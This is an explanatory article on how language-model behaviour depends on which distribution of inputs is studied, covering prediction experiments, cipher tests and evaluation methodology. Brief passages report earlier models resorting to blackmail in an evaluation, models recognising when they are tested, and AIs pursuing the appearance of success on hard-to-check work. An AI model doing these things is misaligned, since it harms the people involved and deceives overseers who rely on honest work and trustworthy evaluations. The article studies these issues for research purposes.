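# Studying AI models "on distribution": what a model does in its own operating regime

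## What does it mean to study a model "on distribution"?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Studying a model "on distribution" means observing it on the kinds of text that it was trained to handle, that it writes itself, or that it receives in use, and asking what goal its behavior serves there. A fixed benchmark instead gives every model the same test items, which evaluators choose in advance. This makes models easy to compare, but the score does not show how often the same successes or failures occur elsewhere.

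Researchers use "on distribution" in several senses, and no single paper appears to have coined the phrase. A distribution is a set of possible texts or situations together with how often each occurs, so the phrase is incomplete unless the writer specifies which distribution. Training data, a model's own writing and real user traffic are different distributions, and a model can behave differently on each.

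### How a language model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context is everything available to it when it produces the next token, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and what the model has already written. Based on this context, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the context, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at temperature one it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

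Predicting one token at a time is enough to fix the probability of a whole text. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give the standard identity for a text of T tokens:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the many numbers inside it) to make these factors as high as possible on a huge collection of existing text. A model with only this training is called a base model. As Raschka notes in *What Does It Mean to Align an LLM*, a base model may know a great deal and still continue a request rather than answer it. For example, given a lone exam question, it might write a second exam question.

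A chat model is a base model further trained to answer as an assistant. Wagner and Abend describe two usual steps. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with helpful responses, then tune it to score highly on a reward model that stands in for human preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained probabilities. Chat models also use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the system's, the user's and the model's text. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* prints the template for Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. Markers open and close the user's turn, which contains the instruction, and another marker opens the assistant's turn. Qwen's base model could handle this template, which surprised the experimenters. Another base model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, mostly repeated its instructions or produced nonsense.

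### Capability and tendency

A capability is something a model can do under the right conditions. Elicitation means bringing out a capability through prompting, tools or extra training. A tendency is what the model does, and how often, without anyone pushing it that way. For example, a person can have the capability to pick locks but little tendency to do so.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call a tendency a "propensity" and describe mathematically how it differs from a capability. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but too much or too little of a tendency can. One of their items offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, although both may be able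 to work out the averages. Only a model whose risk aversion falls within a middle range picks the 50% chance, which has the highest average.

### Three distributions

In the training sense, a model is on distribution when its input resembles the texts and tasks used to train it. For a chat model, the training distribution is a mix of web pages, example dialogues and reward-scored tasks.

In the self-generated sense, "on distribution" refers to text sampled from the model under study. Such text is also called "on-policy", a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Supplied or "off-policy" text is anything in the context written by a person, another model or an editor, including words falsely attributed to the model. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) uses "in-distribution for the model" for tokens that fit the model's own output, and calls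 that output the model's "native distribution". As self-generated text builds up in a long conversation, the conversation can settle into one pattern of topic or style. Researchers call the pattern an attractor state when conversations reach it from many different starting points.

In the deployment sense, "on distribution" refers to the contexts in which people actually use a model, weighted by how often each occurs. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, borrows the term "ecological validity" for how well a test reflects that use.

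Ordinary web pages are on distribution for a chat model in the training sense but not usually in the self-generated sense, because the model starts out by learning from such pages but seldom writes like them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, meaning how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The median was 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. On the model's own chat output it was 0.02 nats, which is close to certainty. The two kinds of text differ in template as well as authorship, so the whole gap can't be attributed to authorship. But when G. and Lindsey held the format fixed, other models' answers still produced higher entropy than Llama's own, and the corresponding base model showed almost no such difference.

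When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools, a typical deployment context includes a lot of text the model did not generate. A coding agent, for example, reads files, search results and error messages. G. and Lindsey did not test contexts that mix supplied and self-generated text, and do not know whether their findings hold there.

The prompts a model receives in deployment become less like its training data over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports that user prompts change considerably, and that this affects models trained on earlier prompts. A model trained on last year's prompts can therefore be off distribution for this year's users.

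Researchers also disagree about which distribution to call "natural". *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) removes the topic from the prompt because topics limit what an observer can see. Together AI's summary of the same work, *What LLMs Think*, describes a chat template as a filter that forces the model into an assistant persona. For G. and Lindsey, natural behaviour is what the chat model does without a prefill, an opening that an experimenter writes into the assistant's answer. Researchers can remove the template to help map everything the network can produce, or keep it to study the model in the role developers trained it for.

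### The rate of a behaviour

The dependence on a distribution can be made exact. Let h be a context, D a distribution of contexts, p(y|h) the probability that the model responds to h with y, and B the set of responses that count as the behaviour in question, such as refusals. The rate of B is

$$r(D) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid h)}\; \mathbf{1}\{y \in B\}$$

The last term, the indicator, equals one when the response belongs to B and zero otherwise. The inner average is therefore the chance of the behaviour in one context, and the outer average weights that chance by how common the context is. The model enters the formula only through p(y|h), so an evaluator who replaces D with another distribution can get a different r from the same model.

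The difference can be large. Suppose a model fails on 20% of hard prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic.

| Invented example | Prompts per 100,000 | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Ordinary prompts | 99,900 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| All traffic | 100,000 | about 0.03% | about 30 |

The failure rate is 20% on a benchmark made only of hard prompts and about 30 per 100,000 in use. Both figures are correct. An operator who expects a million prompts a day needs the rate in use, which predicts about 300 failures a day. The benchmark is more useful to an engineer checking whether a repair worked, since a hundred hard prompts produce about twenty failures to examine, while a random sample of 1,000 real prompts has a 74% chance of producing no failures. The benchmark is also a better guide to what an attacker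 can achieve, because an attacker can keep sending hard prompts.

The failure rate in use changes with the traffic. If hard prompts grow from 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, failures rise from about 30 to about 70 per 100,000 prompts, even though the model hasn't changed. Such shifts are likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that users adapt their prompts to the outputs they receive, so the target distribution keeps changing.

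*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses nearly the same expression, with a general measure of misalignment in place of the indicator. It compares an audit in which the model answers prompts itself with one in which the auditor scores a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. The amount by which the results can differ depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of responses, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the difference in rates cannot exceed that distance. Scoring fixed responses cannot show, for instance, how often the model asks for clarification before it answers.

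The same limit holds when the contexts change but the model stays the same. The rates r(D) and r(D′) differ by at most the total variation distance between D and D′, because the inner average always lies between zero and one. When benchmark items almost never occur in traffic, that distance is close to one, so the limit allows almost any difference between the two rates. Razeghi allows prompts to come from either live traffic or an offline corpus, and these two sources can produce different rates. Replaying recorded user conversations is one way to bring D closer to real use.

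In practice, evaluators estimate r by sampling rather than computing it exactly. For each behaviour under study, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) has Gemini 3.5 Flash write ten inputs that probe for it, samples ten responses to each from the model under test, and reports the fraction that a judge model counts as showing the behaviour. This estimates r for a distribution of probing questions written by Gemini. A hundred responses are enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 60%, but they would usually miss a failure that occurs 30 times in 100,000, and a single response is even less likely to catch it. To catch rare outputs, a participant in the interviews behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT. The estimate also depends on the judge, which determines what falls in B, and *From Approximation to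 Emergence* accordingly counts the scoring rule as part of a benchmark's distribution.

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) treats a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, such as whether the text will fall into a repetition loop. The paper scores a rule by how much information the rule gives about the output under a chosen distribution. In the limiting case, every possible input is equally likely. A rule that held there would cover anything anyone could type, without reference to D, but most of those inputs would be gibberish.

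Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single propensity score depends on the benchmark's mixture of situations, so they estimate an underlying level of the tendency instead. Levels estimated on one benchmark did predict behaviour on held-out tasks. However, the experimenters had deliberately pushed the tendencies up or down, and the questions were easy and multiple-choice, so the evidence does not yet show that the method works for rare behaviour in long, open-ended use. Even with a perfect estimate of the underlying level, we would need a D to predict how many failures users will see.

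Training can also target the test distribution itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* discusses an evaluation in which some earlier models resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of cases for Claude Opus 4. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on it. Anthropic warns that training directly on the evaluation distribution can suppress bad behaviour there without carrying over to other situations, though it also reports gains on other behaviours in its automated assessment. Models may also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise, openly or internally, that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers this a key problem because it may change how models behave. A test can therefore closely match the subject matter of real use and still produce a different rate of the behaviour being measured.

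### What "trying" can mean

We can ask what a model is trying to do without assuming it has a mind. "Trying" has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

Studying a model "on distribution" can mean studying it in terms of the objective that developers used in training. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, stress that training rewards language models for accurately predicting the next token, not for giving good answers or writing working code. On this reading, a base model is trying to predict, and Oh and Linzen (2026) observe that current models do this far better than human readers. But the objective describes the training process and doesn't settle what the finished network does internally. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), saying that a model is "just trying to predict" assumes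 that it chooses each output as the best prediction available, and never writes something early on because it makes later text easier to predict.

"Trying" can also mean producing the continuation to which the model assigns high probability. Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why this meaning is ambiguous. A model that imitates writing about coins should produce "heads" as often as writers do, which may be more than 60%. One that reports the odds should give 60%, and one meant to guess correctly as often as possible should answer "heads" every time. The same output can be a bias or the best possible answer, depending on the task. The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously as Language Models* raises the problem for chat models. A user who asks for news articles from 2030 cannot tell whether the result is a real extrapolation, science-fiction tropes or text that training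 has tuned to sound plausible.

The most demanding reading is a goal that the model pursues across varied situations. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and the coin lies at the far right. After training, the agent always got the coin, but it had not learned to seek coins. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" call for the same moves when the coin is always at the far right, so the two goals can be distinguished only by testing the agent on a level with the coin somewhere else.

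Researchers already use the word in this behavioural way about language models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that pursue the appearance of success and "seem to barely try" on work that is very hard to check. This is an informal judgement, but it could be tested by giving a model the same task with and without a reliable check on the result and seeing whether the quality of the work changes.

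## What task is a language model trained for, and how well does it do it?

Pretraining gives a base model one task, assigning a high probability to the next token in existing text. Even small models do this better than people. In experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, people correctly guessed the next token of ordinary web text about half as often as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Some models that beat the participants write much less coherently than people do, so skill at predicting the next token is a poor guide to skill at the tasks people care about. Later training with examples and rewards makes it harder to say what a model's own task is.

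### People against models

The first experiment measured top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which a predictor's best guess is right. The sixty participants were either staff or advisers of Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group. On a website, they read a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of text from web pages, and guessed the next token. The website then showed them the correct token, and they guessed the one after that. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights, scored higher than every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

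Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the models may have seen parts of OpenWebText in training, but GPT-Neo-125M scored almost the same on text from its training collection (48.1%) as on held-out text (48.3%). The tokens are a more serious problem, because people don't naturally divide text into word fragments. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. It isn't clear how much of this came from easier tokens, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

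Top-1 accuracy ignores everything except the best guess, whereas pretraining scores the probability that a model gives to the correct token. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

L is the average surprise per token, in bits. A predictor that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has an L of 3 and a perplexity of 8, the same as choosing evenly among eight options. Lower values of both mean better prediction. On held-out text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 and the larger GPT-J-6B had one of about 12.

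Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity indirectly. The website showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one written by GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million weights. Participants chose one of eleven levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. These answers give ratios of probabilities. Since a person's probabilities h must add up to one, the ratios are enough to recover the probability of the real token y in context c:

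$$h(y \mid c) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)} \right)^{-1}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which would require 50,000 questions per passage, so the experimenters sampled a few likely alternatives from GPT-2-small and weighted the answers to correct for how often the model produced each one. They also adjusted the scoring so that participants gained nothing by guessing which token a machine had written.

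People again did worse than GPT-2-small, but this evidence is weaker. It rests on 1,640 comparisons at 120 points in the text, and the calculation assumes that all participants share the same probabilities. The estimate is also very sensitive to badly calibrated answers, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. However, the method may also have flattered people, because it made models with known perplexity look better than they were by up to about half a bit, a factor of 1.4 in perplexity. After peer review, one of the experimenters called the original results slightly overstated, particularly for GPT-2-small, but he remained confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use.

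When the results first appeared online, some readers objected that the comparison was unfair. They said that programs called superhuman at Go are compared with people who have trained for years, while these participants had a few hours of training at most. The models had also learned from far more text, in the same tokens as the test, and received it directly instead of reading a screen. One critic argued that the brain may predict words better than people can consciously report. Another suggested testing whether a judge could tell a long passage by a model from one by a person. The experimenters replied that they meant to compare people and models on the metric used to train the models, not on writing quality.

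The objections weaken the result as a measure of what human brains can predict, but they don't weaken it much as evidence about the models, which needed no special prompting to beat motivated people at a task the models had practised throughout pretraining. A worse writer can be a better predictor because a writer needs only one suitable ending for "She was born in", while a predictor has to divide its probability sensibly among years, months, towns and countries.

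Models and people also make different predictions. In a cloze test, people fill in a missing word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites several studies in which models' predictions differed meaningfully from people's choices, and an older one in which people tended to choose common words and words related to the preceding text. Oh and Linzen report that as models have become better at predicting the next word, their predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read. Tests designed around human strengths and weaknesses may therefore miss mistakes that only models make.

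### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, looked for those mistakes by starting from the training task. In what they call a "teleological approach", the researcher identifies the problem the system was trained to solve, its training data and its computational machinery, and then works out where the resulting habits should cause trouble. They compare this trouble to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

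For a language model the problem is next-token prediction on Internet text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that three kinds of probability would affect accuracy, even on tasks with a single correct answer that can be found by following a rule. Their results for GPT-4 include one example of each:

| Factor | Meaning | Accuracy when probability is high | Accuracy when probability is low |
|---|---|---|---|
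| Task | How often Internet text contains examples of the task | 42% (common version of Pig Latin) | 23% (rare version) |
| Output | How probable the correct answer is as a piece of text | 97% (reversing words into a likely sentence) | 53% (into an unlikely one) |
| Input | How probable the supplied text is | 21% (putting a likely sentence into cipher) | 11% (an unlikely one) |

Their best-known test uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Online forums often use the version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. The experimenters took likely sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words and shuffling them, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer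 was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. A short program that moves each letter back 13 places would decode both kinds perfectly.

Bayes' rule explains why the likelihood of the answer matters:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the enciphered message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. If the model computed the fit perfectly, only the correct answer would remain and the second factor would not matter. In practice, the model's estimate of fit is noisy, so several candidates remain and the more common ones have an advantage.

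In one example of this, GPT-4 wrote "changed" where the correct answer said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chanted" fits the cipher three times as well as "changed", but "changed" is twenty times as common in that position. The odds are then 20 to 3 in favour of the wrong word, a probability of about 87%. If the model checked each letter carefully enough to make "chanted" fit a thousand times as well, the odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of the right word. The preference for common text would remain but would rarely cause an error.

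Task frequency had an even larger effect. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, but less than 3% with any other shift. When it failed, it often produced a familiar quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech for one message with a shift of 10. Input probability usually mattered little, except on a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, where a model can answer only if it has seen the fact before.

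McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy, but the same pattern remained. They also acknowledge that any system trained to model text might show this pattern, so the results don't prove that predicting one token at a time causes it. They chose not to analyze the later stages of training because they think pretraining probably matters more, since it is much longer.

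### What changed with reasoning models

The GPT-4 scores date from a 2023 version, and developers have since trained models with rewards for solving problems. OpenAI's o1, an early example, works through the problem in a long chain of thought, hidden from the user, before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the cipher test on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were well above GPT-4's 13% and 51%, but the gap between them was no smaller.

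The effect of task frequency was much weaker in o1. The model scored about equally on common and rare versions of five tasks, but its scores were so high that a difference could have been hard to see. The experimenters therefore made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter *i*, and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, it had to decode less likely sentences written in a shift cipher, and it did better with a shift of 13 than 12. The length of o1's hidden reasoning also differed between tasks on which its accuracy was nearly the same. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

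Later work supports parts of this picture but does not repeat the whole experiment. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for writing better instructions on models including two reasoning systems, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because its instructions explain what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. This suggests that rare tasks are hard partly because the right procedure is hard to find. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) examines the same problem in mathematics, counting and capitalisation by replacing common formats and inputs with rare ones and comparing step-by-step answers with direct ones.

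Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, removed the evidence altogether. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, so a model without a bias would have spread its probability evenly over the possible shifts. Their analysis writes Bayes' rule in logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition:

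$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \eta_i$$

Here y is the model's log-odds for each possible answer to prompt i, u is a bias that all the prompts share, δ is the evidence in that prompt and η is noise. With random strings δ is zero, so averaging over many prompts leaves u. The biases were clearly uneven in all the models, and each model had its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues treat u as a summary of behaviour and don't claim that the network stores such a quantity. The models were small, so we can't infer from them how strong the effect is in a frontier system.

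Nobody appears to have published results from the original cipher test on the leading models of 2026. They may well decode every message correctly, particularly if they can run code. McCoy and colleagues found informally that this helped GPT-4 a great deal. A perfect score would not rule out that the models still favor likely text, as o1's longer reasoning on rare tasks shows.

### From matching text to giving good answers

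Pretraining trains a model to prefer likely text, although this bias is a fault when the task is decoding a cipher. Wagner and Abend distinguish distribution estimation, where a model should reproduce the frequencies in its data, from response prediction, where it should return the single output that scores best. In response prediction, a model guessing the flips of a coin biased towards heads should always answer "heads".

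The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model should match the range of likely continuations or give only the best answer. Given the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a model of English should divide its probability between "are", "is" and other continuations roughly as writers do. If the user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should always give the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who expect the probabilities to match in these two cases can mistake a change of task for a defect in the model. They make the same criticism of studies that treat the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. A model that is 60% sure of a date should still give that date every time, so the probability of its answer can differ from its confidence.

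Preference training pushes a chat model towards response prediction, and the penalty for moving away from the pretrained probabilities limits how far it goes. If that penalty is β times the standard measure of divergence between the new and the pretrained distributions, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the pretrained model and r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%, and that A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. With β equal to 1, the probability of A rises to 80%. With β equal to 0.25, a weaker penalty, it rises to 99%. If only B earned the reward, the same weak penalty would raise B to 97%, even though A was more likely under the pretrained model. Low variety in a chat model's answers can therefore be the intended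 result of its training objective, as Wagner and Abend also point out.

Reward can also teach a model to solve problems that prediction alone does not. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained networks from scratch to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the strings were long and worked examples were scarce, networks trained only to predict the next token failed on new strings. Networks did much better with an added stage of reinforcement learning, in which the network generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. The task is artificial, but developers train reasoning models in the same order.

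The two objectives can be combined in one stage. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and reports better accuracy than standard next-token prediction. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning during pretraining by how much the reasoning improves the prediction. Both methods reward a model for predicting, so even a model that has only been pretrained may have learned to do more than continue text directly.

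This can bring back the conflict between frequencies and best answers. *BOW* (2025) gives the example of a passage ending "Mary is a", where the next word in the data is "nurse" and the model already prefers "nurse" to "doctor". Rewarding the model for reaching the observed word encourages reasoning that treats "nurse" as the only possible next word, although the passage allows others. BOW instead has the model describe the range of plausible next words, and a separate scorer uses that description to predict the actual next word.

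### Which task is the model's own?

A conventional base model has a clear task because developers train it with one objective on one collection of text. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure its perplexity on similar text that it hasn't seen. Whether the finished network has prediction as a goal is a separate question, and one reader of the comparison between human and model predictions pointed out that people can't settle it by looking at the output. Because we predict so much worse than the model, a network with a slightly different goal could look the same to us.

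There are at least two serious candidates for the task a chat model is trained for: predicting text and producing answers that earn a high reward. McCoy and colleagues first gave more weight to pretraining because it takes up most of training. After testing o1, they concluded that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimisation developers applied. Their later view fits the evidence better, since o1 handled rare tasks much better than earlier models but still favoured likely answers. But it is harder to apply because companies rarely publish enough about their training. McCoy and colleagues had to assume that o1 had been trained extensively on next-token prediction, and they could not tell whether its bias arose as it wrote its reasoning or as it chose between lines of reasoning.

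The question is even harder for agents. A coding agent may earn its reward for the final state of a program after hundreds of steps, so there is no correct next token to score each step against. Suppose existing programs often contain a certain bug that the tests used for the reward don't detect. A model that predicted existing code would often reproduce the bug, while one that aimed for the best answer would leave it out. Both versions would pass the tests and earn the same reward, so we couldn't predict from the reward alone whether the agent's code would contain the bug.

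## What do fixed tests get wrong about what a model can do?

A model can have a skill and still score low on a fixed test of it because it misread the task, met an unfamiliar question format or lost track of its earlier work. Fixed tests can also exaggerate the difference between two models when one has had more practice with the format. Researchers have tried to separate skill from these influences by rewording prompts, training every model on the same kind of task and changing the software around the model.

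### Food at the end of the maze

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) compared testing a language model with testing an animal. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end, which gives the mouse a reason to use whatever ability it has. A prompt gives a base model no comparable incentive to answer correctly, because pretraining rewarded it only for predicting how a text continues. The people who wrote the training text made mistakes, so a model that predicts the text well has to reproduce them. If a prompt reads like a weak student's homework, the most likely continuation may be a wrong answer, even when the model could have given the right one. So nost expected prompting to greatly underestimate a model's knowledge.

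The essay proposed "ecological evaluation", in which training rewards the system for using the skill. Experimenters can fine-tune the model on examples of the task with correct answers, or build it into a reinforcement learning agent that has to understand text to earn its reward. Because the system is trained on the task, the model no longer has to infer what the tester wants.

An ecological evaluation measures a model's capability at a task after fine-tuning has added that task to the training distribution. It reveals little about the tendencies of the model people use, because fine-tuning changes the model. Despite the similar name, it may also lack "ecological validity", because the task may not resemble real use.

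One objection is that training may teach the model a skill it did not have. nost replied that experimenters can get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of a network's weights. On this view, light training mostly strengthens or weakens patterns the model already recognises. This reply is less convincing for the long reinforcement learning that developers now use. In the experiments on odd and even strings of bits, for example, reinforcement learning gave networks a skill that next-token training alone had not.

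A reader of the essay raised the opposite objection, that a model might have a capability that fine-tuning also fails to bring out. The essayist agreed that a failed test never proves a skill is absent, but said the same is true of a school exam. A student can easily fail despite knowing the material, but will almost never get full marks by luck without knowing it. Training adds an optimisation process that would score higher if it used the skill, so failure after training is better evidence of inability than failure after a single prompt. How much better depends on the number of examples and the length of training.

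### Guessing what the tester means

If an answer that doesn't attempt the intended task scores zero, we can write the average score as a product:

$$\text{score} = g \times c$$

Here g is the chance that the model attempts the task the tester had in mind, and c is its chance of success when it does. Testers usually want c but observe only the product of g and c. The essay calls the resulting errors "guess-what-I-mean" biases. An invented example shows both.

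| Invented example | Attempts the intended task (g) | Succeeds when it attempts (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Large model | 90% | 70% | 63% |

The small model scores 24% on the test but succeeds at 60% of the tasks it attempts, so the test understates its capability. The test also exaggerates the benefit of size, because the large model scores 2.6 times as high but its success rate on attempted tasks is only 1.17 times as high. Most of the gain comes from understanding the request more often. Larger models tend to be better at both understanding requests and carrying them out, and nost argued that people usually credit the whole gain to skill.

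The wording of the prompt adds noise to test scores, because a small change can affect whether the model recognises the task. The first reasonable prompt an evaluator thinks of may give a poor estimate of the model's ability. Trying many prompts can help, but then the score partly reflects the evaluator's knowledge of language. Prompt searching can also bias comparisons between models, since people may spend more effort on prompts for the newest model than for an old one.

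In one test of historical knowledge, the question-and-answer format hid some of what small models had learned. OpenAI had reported that small models answered "George Washington" when asked for either the first or the second president of the United States, and that only larger ones got both right. Instead of asking questions, nost gave the models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities they gave for each new name. The smaller models' top choice was often wrong, but the correct name was frequently among their ten likeliest. This doesn't show that they knew the order well, and nost warns that the result may not carry over to other prompts.

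### GPT-3 and the much smaller BERT

In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI tested the model mainly with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples of the task, usually 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. The paper also gave scores for BERT-Large, an older Google model about one five-hundredth the size, which researchers had fine-tuned on each task. The two models did about equally well on most tasks.

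In the original draft, nost wrote that either GPT-3 could do much more than few-shot prompts revealed or making the model 500 times larger had achieved very little, and that nobody knew which. A note added in November 2021 corrected this. In March of that year, a paper had described P-tuning, which finds an effective prompt by training a set of numbers instead of choosing words by hand. With this method, GPT models were competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

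P-tuning supports the claim that tests with ordinary prompts had underestimated GPT models. It does not show how capable the largest GPT-3 was, and nost knew of no similar result for a model that big. The original comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large can't show this either, because the models differed in size and in how the experimenters prepared them, and BERT-Large had often learned from more examples. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

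### Translations that the model never attempted

Translation provides more direct evidence, because researchers could read what the model wrote when it failed. GPT-3's translation scores rose as OpenAI added solved examples to the prompt. OpenAI's paper called this "meta-learning", a term it used both for learning a new task from the examples and for recognising a familiar one. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the model was recognising the task. A few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach anyone French, but they can show that the user wants a translation.

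They tested this by changing the format of the prompt. One version contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. Another said that a "masterful French translator" would translate the phrase flawlessly. The table gives their BLEU scores for Curie, a version of GPT-3 that probably has 13 billion weights. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

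| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Ten examples in OpenAI's format raised the score by 9.2 points, while switching to language names and colons raised it by 14.6 points with no examples. In the colon format, ten examples made almost no difference and a single example lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story, so the example's subject carried over into the next translation.

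Reynolds and McDonell tested only French-to-English translation, for lack of time and money. On a smaller version of GPT-3, the colon format without examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-weight model with 64 examples, which is higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test. Some examples may therefore do more than identify the task.

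The blogger janus extended this work in a post that nost summarises. When GPT-3 failed without examples, its output was often a blank line, the same French phrase or a different one, rather than an attempted translation. An average BLEU score can hide this, because a set of mediocre translations can score the same as a mixture of good translations and blanks. As a rough illustration, if attempted translations scored 33 and everything else nearly zero, a model that attempted 56% of them would score about 18.5, close to the 18.7 in the table. An experiment by janus seemed to confirm that attempts were about equally accurate with and without examples, but janus only suspected that this explained most of the translation results and called for much more testing.

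The post also compared ordinary prompts with a control that contained no information about the task. For larger models, more of the total improvement over the control came from the plain request and less came from the examples. Size had made the models better at understanding a request without examples, as the bias about scaling predicts.

GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, also often failed to attempt a task. VentureBeat's *Researchers find language models do a poor job of following basic instructions* describes the Turking Test, in which GPT-2 was asked to do things like write the Nth word of a sentence. It managed this 2% of the time and often ignored the instructions. Developers have since trained chat models to follow instructions, so misread requests are less of a problem.

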